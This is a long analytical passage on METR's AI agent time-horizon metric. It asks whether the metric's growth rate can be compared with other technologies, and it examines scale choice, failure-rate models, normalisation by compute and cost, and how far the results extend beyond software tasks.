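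The best models have gained roughly 15 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) since 2024, in nearly a straight line. When Epoch launched the index, about 5 points corresponded to one doubling of METR's horizon. At that rate, the horizon doubles every four months and grows eightfold in a year, a k of 2.08. The table starts from a model with an ECI of 150 and a two-hour horizon, roughly like GPT-5.

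| | ECI | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| A year earlier | 135 | 15 minutes |
| Starting model | 150 | 2 hours |
| A year later | 165 | 16 hours |

The same progress is linear in one column and exponential in the other. The ECI cannot be ranked against rates of technology improvement because its zero point is arbitrary. A rise from 135 to 150 is an 11% increase, or a k of 0.105, close to that of solar panels. If Epoch AI subtracted 100 from every score, the index's predictions would not change, but the rise would be from 35 to 50, a k of 0.36, about the same as that of processors. Moving the zero could produce any positive k. Epoch AI says that the absolute values mean nothing on their own.

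Epoch claims that the ECI is an interval scale, on which a 10-point gain should be equally impressive anywhere. Lewis disputes this because the spacing comes from the choice of σ. He cites Epoch's own test, in which a straight line with cut-off ends fitted the benchmark scores about as well as the logistic curve (R² of 0.864 and 0.868, though he does not say which is which). The ECI's linear trend is thus no better evidence of the true shape of AI progress than METR's exponential trend.

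Ability scales do contain one ratio quantity, the odds of success. Differences in ability are differences in log-odds, so raising e to the power of the ability gives odds, which have a true zero and can double. Chess ratings use the same mathematics. If METR's curve has a steepness b of 0.6, the odds of success on any given task grow by a factor of e^0.6, or 1.8, each time the horizon doubles. A seven-month doubling time then gives the odds a k of 1.03 (annual factor 2.8), compared with 1.19 for the horizon. Either would rank first among the MIT domains. But as Lewis says of such scales, the odds of answering test questions correctly measure only that, and their relation to wider ability is unknown.

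### Whether the exponential comes from the yardstick

METR's tasks are spread roughly evenly over the logarithm of human time, and some critics suspect that this produces the exponential. *How to game the METR plot* (2025) suggests that the time horizon may add little to plain accuracy, the share of tasks that a model solves. Lewis works the idea out. If a suite spans D doublings of task length, spread evenly, an AI that solves a share S of the tasks has a horizon of about

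h = t_min × 2^(D × S),

where t_min is the length of the shortest task. METR's tasks run from one second to 30 hours, which is 16.7 doublings, so each extra 6% of tasks solved should double the horizon. Lewis finds about 6% in METR's data. A model series that gains a steady 18 percentage points a year would therefore show eightfold yearly growth.

The calculation is right, but the exponential isn't an artefact of spacing. METR fits each AI's results to the human times of individual tasks. Adding a hundred one-hour tasks would greatly change the share solved, but the horizon, the task length at which the AI succeeds half the time, would stay about the same. Evenly spaced tasks make the share solved rise steadily, but the horizon would grow exponentially with any spacing that covered the range well. Lewis grants that the close fit between human time and success is an empirical finding, not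 something METR built in.

He has a stronger argument, which is about people. Studies of how long people take over test questions find that the times follow a roughly lognormal distribution, meaning that their logarithms form a bell curve. A common model makes the time grow exponentially with the gap between the task's difficulty and the person's ability:

t = 10^(difficulty − ability).

An educated adult can recall a multiplication table much faster than a child can work it out, but might need weeks with textbooks to answer an exam question that takes a doctoral student in mathematics far less time. If steadily harder tasks take people exponentially longer, an AI whose ability grows at a steady pace will have an exponentially growing time horizon. The exponential would then describe how human working time increases with difficulty.

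Both descriptions predict the same results, so METR's data can't be used to choose between them. The choice has to depend on what the measure is for. The logarithm of the number of transistors also rises in a straight line, but researchers rank the number itself because that is what chip buyers use. By the same standard, the time horizon belongs on the list if people get use from longer tasks in proportion to their length. Lewis partly accepts that they do, since employers pay for labour by the hour and "twice as long" is a reasonable first guess at "twice as productive". METR is more cautious and says that doubling the horizon doesn't double the degree of automation. An agent that needs half as many human interventions may fail in more complicated ways that take longer to fix.

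Lewis's argument refutes the claim that AI capability is improving faster than any other technology. It leaves intact the narrower claim that the length of software task AI can complete, measured by the time skilled contractors need, has grown faster than any figure of merit in the measured collections.

### Rival trajectories

Ranking by k assumes exponential growth, and some critics doubt that METR's data can establish it. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, used an item-response model to fit four curves for ability over time to the TH1.1 data. A straight line makes the horizon grow exponentially, a quadratic and a power law can make it grow faster than that, and the fourth curve levels off. All four fit the data about equally well. For the straight line, Moss finds a doubling time of 4.3 months (95% credible interval 3.7 to 5.1), or a k of 1.93 (a factor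 of 6.9 per year).

The four shapes give similar results for the past but different forecasts. The table lists Moss's average dates for two milestones at 50% success. The last column is calculated from those dates and shows the average k between them.

| Shape of ability over time | Horizon of one month | Horizon of 125 years | Implied k between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 | July 2032 | 1.9 (6.8) |
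| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 | 3.0 (21) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | December 2029 | 3.5 (33) |
| Levelling off | Almost never | Almost never | – |

A commenter close to METR's work replied that METR has data back to 2019, and guessed that only the straight line and a slightly faster power law would fit the whole period. Moss refitted the curves to all the data and still found almost no difference in fit, though the data showed a visible kink that no single smooth curve fit well. The power-law fit, however, gave no support to growth slower than exponential.

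Moss also argues that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long, because they don't account for how much tasks of the same length vary in difficulty. A statistician who works with METR disputes this and gets 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's from a similar model. The dispute matters little for ranking, since Moss says the effect is a shift in level that moves forecasts by at most about a year.

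Lewis offers a different explanation for the faster growth since 2024. METR's suite combines very short tasks, all under a minute, with the longer HCAST tasks. An HCAST task is roughly a chain of small steps, and an AI has to get all of them right. In a 20-step task, raising the success rate per step from 90% to 95% raises the chance of finishing from 12% to 36%. The longer tasks would then separate strong models from weak ones more sharply, and steady progress would appear to speed up as models moved from one set to the other. Lewis suspects a similar effect in the ECI, because many new reasoning tests joined it in 2024, just as companies began to release models trained to reason at length, but he calls the case for this far from conclusive. If he is right, the fact that both measures show an acceleration is only weak evidence that one occurred.

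The time horizon can still be ranked by its long-run average rate since 2019, which is on record and which all the rival shapes reproduce. But those shapes undermine any claim that the rate is a stable property of the technology, as k seems to be for electric motors. Lewis's seam matters more for the ranking, because the figures that put the time horizon far above genome sequencing and the predicted software domains all come from after the supposed seam. On the long-run k, the time horizon still leads the measured technologies, but by a much smaller margin.

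### Evidence that would decide

METR could test Witkin's claim by paying specialists and generalists to do the same tasks at every length, from minutes to days. The published k would need no change if specialists' advantage is constant. If the advantage grows with task length, the results would show how much lower k should be. The individual timings that METR already holds would help, and Moss also names them as missing data.

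Nguyen and Fithian's plot of difficulty against human time is the useful check for the longer tasks in TH2. A new flat stretch would mean that some of the latest doublings required little gain in ability, and a steep one would mean that a slowdown in the horizon's growth hid steady gains in ability. The plot needs only individual run results and human times, though many of those times are estimates.

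Solving the scale problem requires evidence from outside the task suites on whether the value of a completed task and its difficulty for AI both grow in proportion to the time it takes a human. If they do, an hour of task length is about as valid a measure as a watt per dollar. One early result is discouraging. On SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs with real prices, OpenAI found that a job's price didn't correlate with a model's success rate, although price should roughly follow the hours an engineer needs. The METR researcher who reports this says he still doesn't know why.

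## The view that the measure must be converted before it is ranked

The time horizon can be converted into a quantity that engineers already track before it is ranked, which is a middle position between ranking it as it stands and refusing to rank it. One conversion turns the horizon into a failure rate, which reliability engineers measure for pumps and hard disks. The other divides it by the computing power or money behind it, much as battery researchers divide stored energy by weight. As a failure rate, the horizon still improves faster than the measured technologies, though the size of its lead becomes uncertain. Relative to computing power, the long-run trend loses most or all of that lead.

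### From horizon to failure rate

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applies survival analysis, the statistics of how long things last before they fail. He supposes that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, counted in human time, however far it has already got. If the agent completes half of all tasks of length h, it completes a quarter of the tasks of length 2h, because each is two stretches of length h and the agent has to survive both. In general its success rate on a task of length t is

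S(t) = 2^(−t/h) = exp(−r × t), where r = ln 2 / h.

The 50% horizon h is then a half-life, like that of a radioactive isotope, and r is the failure rate per minute of human time. An agent with a horizon of 60 minutes has a failure rate of about 1.2% per minute and a mean time between failures, 1/r, of 87 minutes. Doubling the horizon to 120 minutes halves the failure rate and doubles the time between failures to 173 minutes.

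Ord's reason for expecting a constant rate is that a long task is a chain of subtasks, any of which can end the attempt. It doesn't matter how finely anyone divides the chain, since one 60-minute task carries the same risk as six 10-minute ones. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, give a version with separate steps. If each of n independent steps fails with probability ε, the number of steps an agent can complete with success rate q is

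n = ln q / ln(1 − ε) ≈ −ln q / ε.

With an error rate of 1% per step, an agent has an even chance of completing 69 steps. Halving the error rate to 0.5% doubles the number of steps to 138.

Fogelson and colleagues also explain why it matters whether one measures success or failure. They imagine two software engineers who use coding agents. One checks the agent's code after every few hours' worth of human work and wants it to be right over that interval, and the other wants to hand over the longest task possible. If the failure rate halves three times, an agent that started at 50% success on a one-hour task rises to 71%, 84% and then 92%, so the first engineer gains less each time. The second engineer sees the horizon go from one hour to two, four and eight. The success rate can't grow exponentially for long because it is capped at 100%, but the failure rate can keep halving.

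The conversion partly answers the objection about scales. A failure rate has a true zero, so a k can be calculated for it, unlike for ability scores. Under the half-life model, the time between failures has the same k as the horizon, which is 1.22 (an annual factor of 3.4) at Kwa and colleagues' doubling time of 207 days. The time horizon would then still rank first, but as a measure of reliability.

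### Testing the half-life model

The half-life model has only one adjustable number per agent, so it predicts a fixed ratio between an agent's horizons that can be tested against METR's data. The 80% horizon should be ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 ≈ 0.322 times the 50% horizon.

Ord compared this with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in METR's first paper, whose horizons were 59 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80%. The ratio is 3.9, which he considered within the margin of error. But Kwa and colleagues found ratios of four to six across their models, all above the predicted ratio. Claude Opus 4.5 is much further off, with a ratio of almost 11. On TH1, METR put its 50% horizon at 289 minutes and its 80% horizon at 27.

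Most of the excess for Claude Opus 4.5 probably comes from its slope b, which METR fits separately for each model. A ratio of 11 requires a b of about 0.4 instead of the usual 0.6, and the slope for a single strong model is noisy because it depends on a few very long tasks. Applying the full 20% correction in METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) to the 289 minutes alone would lower the ratio to about 9.

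Fits that give every model the same slope lose little accuracy. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) had only overall scores for some benchmarks, so it assumed a slope of 0.6 for every model on them. When METR tried the same shortcut on its own task suite, the horizons stayed within a factor of two of those from the full method, usually within 25%. Nguyen and Fithian's statistical model, which predicted better than METR's, also gives every AI the same slope. With a shared slope of 0.6, every agent's 80% horizon is one-fifth of its 50% horizon.

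The gap between 5 and 3.1 remains after this correction. Agents fail on short tasks more often than the half-life model allows, and they succeed on long tasks more often too. Hamilton (2026) measured the mismatch by fitting METR's data with a Weibull curve, which engineers use for parts that wear out:

S(t) = exp(−(t/L)^κ).

Here L sets the length scale and κ (kappa, unrelated to the improvement rate k) sets the shape. If κ is 1, the curve is Ord's half-life model. If κ is above 1, the failure rate rises with time, as it does for a car part that wears out. If κ is below 1, the failure rate falls, so an agent that gets through the start of a task becomes less likely to fail.

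Hamilton found a κ below 1 for every model, and between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best ones. A κ of 0.7 reproduces METR's ratio of 5. For the people who had attempted the tasks, κ was about 0.37, which fits a pattern Ord had noticed in Kwa and colleagues' data. People succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. At a constant failure rate, they would have succeeded on 6% of 12-hour tasks, but they succeeded on more than 20%. A κ of 0.37 gives 22%.

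In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord accepted Hamilton's result and wrote that agents "probably don't have a constant hazard rate". Claude Opus 4.5 puzzled him because its long 50% horizon and ordinary 80% horizon had led him to expect a low κ like that of people, but Hamilton's estimate was similar to those for other models. That also suggests that the ratio of 11 between the two horizons is mostly noise.

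The table gives the number of times by which each curve shortens the horizon when the required success rate rises above 50%.

| Curve | 80% success | 90% success | 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-life model | 3.1 | 6.6 | 69 |
| METR's curve, b = 0.6 | 5.0 | 13 | 200 |
| Weibull, κ = 0.6 | 6.6 | 23 | 1,160 |

For an agent with a five-hour horizon, the 99% horizon could be four minutes, a minute and a half, or 16 seconds, and METR's data aren't enough to determine which. Hamilton found that the Weibull curve fitted better for seven models and METR's curve for another seven, and he estimated that distinguishing the two at very high success rates would take more than 10,000 tasks. Even the 80% figure is disputed. The ratio of 5 would become 50 using Moss's estimate in *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, and 2.5 using the estimate of the statistician who disagrees with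 him. There is therefore no reliable starting level for comparing agents with machines that must work 99 times out of 100.

The improvement rate is more reliable than the level. If the shape of the curve stays the same while models improve, the horizons at all success rates grow in proportion to L and so improve at the same rate k. Ord reports that κ has changed little over the years and that progress has come through L. Any curve that keeps its shape, including Ord's, would therefore explain the nearly equal doubling times Kwa and colleagues found at 50% and 80% success.

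However, the failure rate no longer halves when the horizon doubles. At a fixed task length, it falls by a factor of 2^κ, so its k is κ times the horizon's k. With a κ of 0.6, each doubling of the horizon cuts the failure rate by a factor of only 1.5, and the long-run k drops from 1.22 to 0.73 (an annual factor of 2.1). The time horizon would still rank slightly ahead of optical transmission, whose k is 0.65.

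The shape also seems to have been unstable lately. In the discussion below *METR Time Horizons*, an early 2026 forum post on METR's TH1.1 results, commenters noticed that the 80% horizons had grown more slowly than the 50% ones since o3. They wrote that Claude Opus 4.6 was on a straight line with o3 and GPT-5.2 at 80%, but appeared to jump above the trend at 50%. One took this as evidence that noise had inflated the newest 50% horizons. If so, reliability has improved more slowly since 2025 than the headline doubling times imply.

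### Failure within a single task

Hamilton's result seems to show that agents become more reliable as they get further into a task. METR's curve can't show that, because its points at different lengths come from different tasks. Ord noted in a footnote to his first paper that some tasks may be harder per minute than others, and that averaging over them makes the failure rate appear to fall.

Suppose an agent has a half-life of 20 minutes on the hard half of its tasks and five hours on the easy half. On one-hour tasks it succeeds 12.5% of the time in the hard half and 87% in the easy half, or about 50% overall. Its overall success rate reaches 80% at about 13 minutes, so its 50% horizon is 4.5 times as long as its 80% horizon. That ratio is within the range Kwa and colleagues measured, although the agent's failure rate is constant within each task.

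Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that a mixture of tasks with constant failure rates can produce the whole of METR's curve whenever the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon or less. Most of METR's ratios meet that condition. The failed test therefore rules out a single half-life per agent, but each task could still have its own half-life.

Zhao got more information from METR's repeated runs. If an agent has a constant failure rate during a task, it is as likely to succeed twice at a one-hour task as once at a two-hour task of the same difficulty per minute. The curve for two successes in a row should then be the curve for a single success, shifted by one doubling of task length. A smaller shift indicates that the failure rate rises as a task goes on, and a falling rate would produce a larger shift.

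In METR's public data, the shift was not clearly above one for any model. The median for the 20 models that Zhao could analyse in TH1.1 was 0.66. For each of the five strongest models in TH1, the whole 95% interval was below one. The result is less clear in TH1.1, where none of the ten strongest models had an interval entirely below one when Zhao used only the tasks that people had been timed on. The paper is a single-author preprint, and AI assistants did much of its mathematics and code. It also assumes that repeated runs are independent, which the data can't confirm. It gives good reason to doubt that agents become more reliable as they work, and weaker reason to think that they deteriorate.

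A shift of 0.66 corresponds to a κ of about 1.5 within a task. On that estimate, a doubled horizon cuts the failure rate on a given task almost threefold, and the long-run k of 1.22 becomes about 1.85 (6.4). The failure-rate conversion therefore gives a k from 0.73 to 1.85, depending on how tasks differ from one another. Even 0.73 is above the rate of the fastest measured MIT domain, though below the rates of DNA sequencing and Lienhard's early computers.

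Zhao gives two explanations for a κ above 1. Mistakes may accumulate, so that an agent in its fifth hour is building on its earlier errors. Or difficulty for an AI may grow faster than human time does, in which case the failure rate doesn't show what happens during a task. The second explanation brings back the problem that conversion was supposed to solve, because the failure rate is still measured in human minutes.

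### Self-driving cars

That problem doesn't arise where human time represents a physical distance. METR's domain study includes a series for Full Self-Driving, the driver-assistance software in Tesla cars. The series is based on the average distance between disengagements, the moments when the driver takes over. The data come from a website that combines data from surveys and two tracking apps. METR discarded software versions with few recorded miles, gave city and highway driving equal weight, and converted miles to time by assuming 30 miles per hour in cities and 60 on highways. It then multiplied by ln 2 to convert the mean time between failures into a 50% horizon.

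Because the assumed speeds never change, minutes of driving are proportional to miles, so this horizon has the same k as miles per disengagement. A constant failure rate is also more plausible for driving than for programming, because the second hour of a motorway journey is much like the first, whereas the second hour of debugging depends on what happened in the first.

The horizon for Tesla's software doubled in about 20 months, which is a k of 0.42 (an annual factor of 1.5). Among the MIT domains, that would rank between memory chips (0.43) and processors (0.36), which is fast for a technology but ordinary for electronics. METR's software horizons grow with a k about three times as large, even on the long-run trend.

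The driving data are poor. Drivers may switch the software on only where they expect it to work well, and changes in their habits could make progress look faster or slower than it was. METR also suspects that Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, is far ahead of Tesla, but Waymo doesn't publish the figures METR would need. The series therefore covers only Tesla's software, whereas the other datasets are meant to track the best performance achieved by any system.

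Still, it shows that expressing progress in human time doesn't by itself produce extreme growth rates. The difference more likely comes from the kind of work being measured. METR's programming tasks are cheap to run and a computer can score them, which makes them easy to train on.

### The horizon and computing power

The time horizon lacks the constraint that most figures of merit carry, and developers have spent steeply rising amounts on the models behind it.

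Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, compared the two trends for OpenAI. They estimated the company's yearly spending on computing for research and development from its tax filings and data compiled by Epoch AI, then converted the dollars into numbers of calculations. The total includes training runs and experiments but not the computing used to serve customers. From 2018 to 2025, this total and the time horizon both grew roughly exponentially and at nearly the same rate. *METR Time Horizons* puts the growth of both at three to four times a year.

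A seven-month doubling time multiplies the task horizon by 3.3 a year. Compute grew by a factor of three to four a year, so the horizon per unit of compute stayed roughly flat, changing by a factor of 0.8 to 1.1 a year. By this measure, AI agents would rank near the bottom of the list, with carbon black and hybrid corn.

That calculation is too harsh because a developer that doubles its compute would have to double its time horizon to keep the same ratio. Dividing by weight suits batteries because stored energy rises in proportion to weight, but the time horizon does not rise in proportion to compute. Whitfill and colleagues tested this with two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members use the same training methods but different amounts of compute. In each family, the logarithm of the horizon rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of training compute, with a slope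 of 0.454. Doubling the compute therefore raised the horizon by a factor of only 2^0.454, or 1.37.

A fairer method is to ask how fast the horizon would grow if compute stayed fixed. Whitfill and colleagues' model splits the growth rate as

k(horizon) = 0.454 × (k(training compute) + k(algorithms)),

where the last term describes how much less compute a developer needs each year to get the same result. They estimate it at 1.265, a saving of about 3.5 times a year. With constant training compute, the horizon would then grow with a k of 0.454 × 1.265 = 0.57 (an annual factor of 1.8). That is between wireless transmission, at 0.50, and optical transmission, at 0.65. A developer with a constant budget in dollars would do somewhat better, because chips also become cheaper.

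The 0.57 figure is uncertain. The 95% interval for the algorithmic term runs from 0.67 to 3.6. The slope comes from only two model families, and the horizons for one of them were estimated from other benchmarks. The curves also flatten somewhat at the top.

The next table applies both methods to METR's doubling times, with compute growing by a factor of three to four a year. It uses the same growth rate for training compute as for total research compute, since Whitfill and colleagues assume that the two grow in proportion. Each cell gives k, with the annual factor in brackets.

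| Doubling time | Horizon as measured | Divided by compute | With compute held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 1.19 (3.3) | −0.2 to 0.1 (0.8–1.1) | 0.56 to 0.69 (1.8–2.0) |
| 131 days | 1.94 (6.9) | 0.55 to 0.84 (1.7–2.3) | 1.31 to 1.44 (3.7–4.2) |
| 3.6 months | 2.31 (10.1) | 0.92 to 1.21 (2.5–3.4) | 1.68 to 1.81 (5.4–6.1) |
| 89 days | 2.86 (17.4) | 1.47 to 1.76 (4.4–5.8) | 2.23 to 2.36 (9.3–10.6) |

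On the long-run trend, the time horizon no longer clearly ranks first. It has grown much faster than compute since 2023, so if compute kept growing at its old pace, much of the recent growth must have another source. *METR Time Horizons* attributes this growth to reinforcement learning. Companies had used little of their compute for it, so they could increase that share quickly without their total compute growing any faster. The post predicts a return to seven-month doublings in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share. The 3.6-month doubling time reported for TH2 does not show that slowdown yet, though the period it covers is unknown.

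Whitfill and colleagues' model also implies that the horizon's growth rate depends on how fast spending grows. In the model, algorithms improve because researchers use compute for experiments, so halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the horizon. The formula resembles Wright's law, in which k is proportional to the growth of production. OpenAI projects that its spending growth will slow after about 2028. On that path, the model predicts a one-month horizon at 50% success in 2033 instead of 2029. When the researchers added the growth of OpenAI's staff to the calculation, halving compute growth still cut horizon growth by about 45%. Their model assumes that AI systems will not speed up research enough to make up for a shortage of compute.

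The link between compute and failure rates is less well understood. According to Fogelson and colleagues, the standard scaling laws for language models imply that halving the error rate takes about 90 times as much training compute. If the horizon is inversely proportional to the error rate per step, doubling the horizon should also take about 90 times as much. Whitfill and colleagues' slope implies a factor of only 4.6. The two results use different kinds of error, since the scaling laws describe how well a model predicts the next piece of text, while an agent can notice and repair a bad step. The discrepancy is a reason not to treat the failure rate per step as a measured quantity.

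### The cost of running an agent

Training is only part of the expense, and a buyer cares more about what an agent costs to run. METR deliberately leaves out running costs and lets agents use enough computation for their performance to level off, so the horizon is closer to a measure of peak performance than of performance per dollar.

In *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, an AXRP podcast interview recorded in September 2025, METR's David Rein said that METR capped each attempt at about 8 million tokens. He estimated that, for the longer tasks, this cost at most a tenth as much as paying a qualified person. He didn't have exact figures, partly because providers charge less for text that a model has already processed. He expected very long tasks to become expensive as models learn to make better use of more computation. Ord (2025), in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*,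 complained that almost nobody was asking whether costs were growing along with horizons.

Ord's half-life model shows how cost and reliability combine. The forum post *Agent Economics* uses it to argue that an agent's cost per success rises exponentially with task length, while the cost of a person rises in a straight line. Suppose that an agent costs c for each hour of human work it attempts, and a person costs w. An agent with horizon h needs 2^(t/h) attempts on average to succeed once at a task of length t, so its cost per success is c × t × 2^(t/h). The person costs w × t. The two are equal at

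t* = h × log₂(w/c).

An agent ten times cheaper than a person breaks even on tasks 3.3 times as long as its horizon. At a hundred times cheaper, it breaks even at only 6.6 times its horizon, whereas doubling the horizon doubles the break-even length. The post concludes that price cuts alone can do little to extend the range of tasks for which agents pay off.

The formula assumes that somebody can recognise a success at no cost and that each attempt is independent of the others. The second assumption is often false, because most of METR's tasks come out the same way on every run, and retrying doesn't help on a task that the agent always fails. On the other hand, a Weibull curve with a κ of 0.6 would put the break-even point for the cheaper agent at 7.4 horizons instead of 3.3, because success falls off more slowly on long tasks.

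Break-even length, the longest task for which an agent costs less than a person, is a sensible engineering measure. If the cost of agents relative to people stays constant, break-even length has the same k as the horizon. If the cost of an attempt rises faster than the length of the task, as Rein expected it eventually would, break-even length has a lower k. Nobody has published the cost series needed to tell which has happened.

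### Hours of work as a price

Economists have measured technical progress in human time before. William Nordhaus priced light by the hours a worker had to work to buy a given amount of it, and he measured the progress of computers starting from calculation by hand. These studies are the best precedent for a list that includes both human time and physical performance, but they use human time differently from METR.

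In Nordhaus's study of light, hours of work are a price. The output is an amount of light, a physical quantity, and hours replace dollars as the constraint in the denominator. If an hour's wages buy 100 units of light in one year and 200 in another, light per hour of work has doubled. METR puts human time in the numerator, as a measure of the size of the task, and has no denominator. Someone can accept hours as a price without accepting them as a measure of difficulty.

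His comparison with hand calculation is closer to METR's, because a person and a machine do the same job. But his measure credits a computer that does a million sums with replacing a million times the labour of one sum. METR excludes that kind of gain by counting only serial work, so its measure rises only when an agent can finish a longer piece of connected work.

METR's results could be restated in Nordhaus's way, as hours of skilled work completed per hour's wages spent on the agent. Rein's estimate implies a figure of at least ten on the longer tasks if every attempt succeeds, and about five if half of them do. These figures are for a single date, and estimating k requires figures from at least two dates.

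### What a proper figure of merit would need

The closest match to the measures in the compiled datasets would be the time horizon at a fixed cost. For each model, METR would have to record what every attempt cost at the time, adjust for inflation, and estimate the horizon under several spending limits, such as $10 and $100 per attempt. It would need several limits because an agent's horizon rises with its budget before leveling off, and newer models may level off later. Rein said METR wanted to do something similar once costs became important, by plotting the best success rate available at each cost.

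Because METR can no longer run some older models, the series would probably have to start in 2023 or later, so it would cover the fast period but miss the slow one. Researchers could also calculate the horizon at constant training compute directly if developers published the compute used to train each model. Most current estimates of that compute come from outsiders.

Zhao proposes studying the failure rate by cutting the same task into versions of different lengths and running each several times. Researchers could also insert a mistake partway through and see whether the agent recovers. These tests would distinguish agents that get worse as they work from tasks that are harder than their human completion times suggest. They would also show whether doubling the horizon cuts the failure rate by a factor of 1.5, 2 or 3, and therefore whether the long-run k is nearer 0.7 or 1.9.

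## Whether the rate holds on other tasks and in real work

METR's headline rates come from software and machine-learning tasks that a computer can score. Researchers of technical change treat batteries and capacitors as separate domains, although both store energy, but "tasks" has no such boundaries. The same AI model can repair code, answer chemistry questions, click through a website and assess a philosophical argument, and it may be improving at these at different rates.

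A model's time horizon can be two hours for code and two minutes for another kind of task without affecting the ranking, as long as the ratio between them stays constant, because k is then the same for both. If the growth rates differ, METR's k would describe only one kind of task, and the rank of "AI agents" would depend on which tasks went into the average.

### Existing benchmarks

In July 2025 METR looked for the trend in nine existing benchmarks outside its own suite, each with some estimate of how long people take and published scores for many leading models. They covered competition mathematics, graduate-level science questions, competitive programming, using a desktop computer or website, and other work. METR fitted the same kind of curve as before, with an extra term for lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions. It estimated each model's horizon and slope together when a benchmark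 gave separate scores for easy and hard questions, and assumed a slope b of 0.6 when there was only an overall score.

On the software and reasoning benchmarks, the best horizons were roughly 50 to 200 minutes and doubled every two to six months, which means they grew by a factor of 4 to 64 a year (k = 1.39 to 4.16). On a mock version of the AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, they doubled about every three months, or grew by a factor of 16 a year (k = 2.77). Horizons for operating a computer were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew about as fast, which put them around two years behind. Tesla's driving software was the clear exception, with a doubling time of 20 months. METR found no domain in which growth was clearly slower than exponential.

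The computer-use results are good evidence for a common rate because the horizons grow at a similar pace despite being at a very different level, but they come from only two benchmarks. OSWorld's developers traced 75% of the failures they examined to inaccurate mouse clicks. If a single weak skill holds the horizon down, fixing it could produce a jump that has little to do with the long-run trend. METR notes that clicking may not explain the similarly poor results on the other benchmark, WebArena, where agents can read the page's underlying text.

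The three-month figure for mathematics depends heavily on how METR estimated the human times, since nobody timed competitors on each question. METR assumed that the longest question takes five times as long as the shortest, then divided each time by the question's success rate to allow for people who fail. Those rates fall from 98% on the first question to 10% on the last, so the adjustment widens the range of lengths from 5-fold to 49-fold, or from 2.3 doublings to 5.6. Without it, the doubling time would be about seven months, assuming the adjustment grows evenly along the scale. METR made no such adjustment on its own software suite, so the two rates aren't quite comparable.

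The assumed slope also affects the estimated trend. METR could compare its full method with the shortcut on LiveCodeBench, the competitive-programming benchmark. Success there falls with task length much more steeply than a b of 0.6 implies, so the shortcut overestimated the horizons of models with high overall scores, which made the estimated trend too fast.

METR also doubted that its nine benchmarks were a fair sample. Developers can easily train on benchmark tasks, and benchmark designers may prefer fields where they expect progress soon. Management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, depend on skills that hardly appear in any of the nine. METR wrote that it did not know how large the gap between benchmarks and real tasks was, or whether the gap was a constant factor or a difference in rate.

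### Tasks without a usable horizon

For some work, the time horizon has no growth rate because longer tasks aren't harder. METR therefore left a benchmark out of the main analysis if, for more than half of the models, doubling the length of a task raised the odds of failure by less than 28%.

Task length only weakly predicts success on questions about videos. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly about clips under two minutes long and 67.4% about clips of 30 to 60 minutes. Extrapolating that decline would put its 50% horizon beyond 1,000 minutes, about the point at which METR stopped trusting its software measurements for much newer models. To check whether irrelevant footage explained the weak relationship, METR ran GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, on 3,000 questions from CG-Bench, which records how much of each video a viewer needs to see. Each doubling of the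 necessary footage lowered the success rate by only 0.9 percentage points, and the 95% interval included zero. On software tasks with b = 0.6, doubling the length lowers an agent's success rate by about 15 points near the 50% mark.

METR's explanation is that a question about a video stays about the same size as the video gets longer, so answering it takes few extra steps, whereas a longer debugging job takes many more.

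The relation between human time and model success can also disappear as models improve. On GPQA Diamond, the hardest set of graduate-level science questions, human time seemed to predict success well for GPT-4 Turbo but badly for the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro. Once a model answers nearly every question correctly, its few errors no longer fall mainly on the questions that take people a long time. In a third case, SWE-Lancer, a job's price failed to predict success, and METR advises against calculating a horizon in dollars there.

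METR suggests reporting plain accuracy, speed or the gain in a worker's productivity for such tasks. Those measures could be ranked, but none could be compared directly with the software horizon. A long horizon on code also doesn't show that a model can do everything that takes people equally long. Marcus makes this point about Claude Mythos Preview's 16 hours in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, giving the example of watching a new two-hour film and discussing its plot sensibly. The video benchmarks don't refute his point, since answering multiple-choice questions about a clip is a much narrower task.

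### Physical, long and loosely defined work

METR's January 2026 note on the limits of its method reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, had a horizon of about two minutes at making coffee in the real world. Its software horizon on TH1 was 122 minutes, about 60 times as long. A result from one model doesn't show how fast the horizon for physical work is growing. METR had also listed cybersecurity tests such as CVE-Bench among the experiments it still wanted to run.

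The note also describes a possible bias in METR's own suite. Like most benchmark designers, METR mostly writes tasks that models can't do yet but may manage within one or two years. Models then become able to do those tasks roughly when expected, which could give a higher k than a random sample of work would. METR tries to make the tasks equally fair to people and models, but it can't rule out the bias. In TH1.1, changing the set of tasks altered the trend, which led METR to stress the importance of defining which tasks a suite is meant to represent.

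That definition gets harder to apply as tasks get longer. Every task in METR's original suite is self-contained, while most projects that take months involve other people. In its note, METR considers whether an AI with a three-year horizon could replace someone on a three-year project with the usual feedback from a manager, or do the whole job alone. METR concludes that there is no right answer, because no task in the suite involves interacting with a human. Lee makes a similar point about ordinary workplaces, where goals change during a project and colleagues may disagree afterwards about whether somebody did it well. Most of the tasks also don't require using a scarce resource efficiently, a difference Witkin takes from METR's own list.

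### Tasks that need judgement

Kinniment and colleagues included some loosely defined tasks in METR's November 2026 update. Newsroom America, summarising MIT Technology Review, describes two of them, both relevant to automating AI research. In one, models had to design new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the proposals and considered none of them useful. In the other, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

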